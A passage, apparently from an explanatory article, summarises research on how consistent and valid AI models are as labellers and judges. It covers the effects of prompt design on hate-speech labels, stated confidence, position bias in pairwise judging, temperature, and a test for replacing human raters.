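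Labels from the same model and design were very consistent, with a median kappa of 0.91. When only the design changed, the median fell to 0.76. If anything, this understates the drop, because the researchers compared each design's most common label over three runs, which smooths out some random variation. Agreement with the majority of human raters was 0.54.

Seemingly harmless choices of design and model affected the results a great deal. Depending on those choices, between 14.5% and 53.0% of the same tweets were labelled hateful. Showing tweets in batches lowered the share labelled offensive by 5.9 percentage points on average. It raised the share labelled hateful in three models and lowered it in four, so a correction that worked for one model could make another's results worse. An ordinary margin of error for the share of offensive tweets would be ±1.5 points, but allowing for the choice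 of design and model increased it to ±12.8 points.

Task design also affects human raters. Reiter and colleagues compared the models with people who had labelled the same tweets under five versions of the task. They left out the AI designs that asked for confidence because no human version did. The share of tweets labelled offensive varied 1.4 times as much across the AI designs as across the human ones, and the share labelled hateful varied 1.9 times as much. These ratios are approximate because the two sets of designs weren't identical. Judging both labels together led people to call fewer tweets offensive but led models to call more of them offensive, so testing a question on people can't replace testing it on the model.

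Asking a model how confident it is doesn't solve this. Reiter and colleagues found that stated confidence matched agreement with the model's own labels much better than agreement with people. It matched agreement across designs quite well on average, but that doesn't show which labels would change. A model that always gives 90% confidence would also match on average if 90% of its labels stayed the same across designs. Confidence also fell by 6.6 points for offensive language when the same tweets came in batches, and asking for a confidence score changed some of the labels.

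The seven models included GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, and several much older ones, but no Claude or Gemini models. Newer models may be steadier. The researchers also kept the basic instructions the same, so they didn't measure the effect of rewording them.

Even a rater that gave the same answer under every design could be consistently wrong. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 AI models as judges of which reply is better. Two of them, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored above 0.95 for test-retest reliability but strongly favoured one position. The researchers showed each pair in both orders, so a judge with no position bias would have picked each position half the time, but Qwen picked one position in about 69% of its verdicts. High reliability doesn't rule out this bias, because a judge that always picked the first reply would have perfect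 test-retest reliability. Some newer and larger models, such as Claude Opus 4.6, showed almost no position bias.

How consistently an AI model rates the same content depends partly on its settings. Norman and colleagues cite research in which AI judges gave the same verdict more than 95% of the time at a "temperature" of 0, the setting that makes a model's output least random, but as little as 70% of the time at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature makes the labels more consistent, but it doesn't give the model more information about what people value.

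Comparing an AI rater with human raters is a weaker check when the human ratings are unstable. *AltRA-Test* (2026) presents a test of whether an AI model can stand in for a human rater, and the test is easier to pass when people disagree more. In the paper's experiments, a model that labelled at random never passed when human agreement was above 0.1, but began to pass below that. The paper recommends using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. It also found that a model that followed a minority group's view rarely passed when the majority dominated the pool of raters. On the most divisive subjects, a developer could therefore approve an AI rater that labels at random, or reject one that represents a minority well.

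An AI rater should therefore go through the same combined study as the human raters, with reworded questions and swapped replies as well as exact repeats. If it passes, a developer can use it to apply a rule such as "the reply must not take a side on assisted dying" consistently. People should decide whether that rule is right, including people whose answers may change over time.
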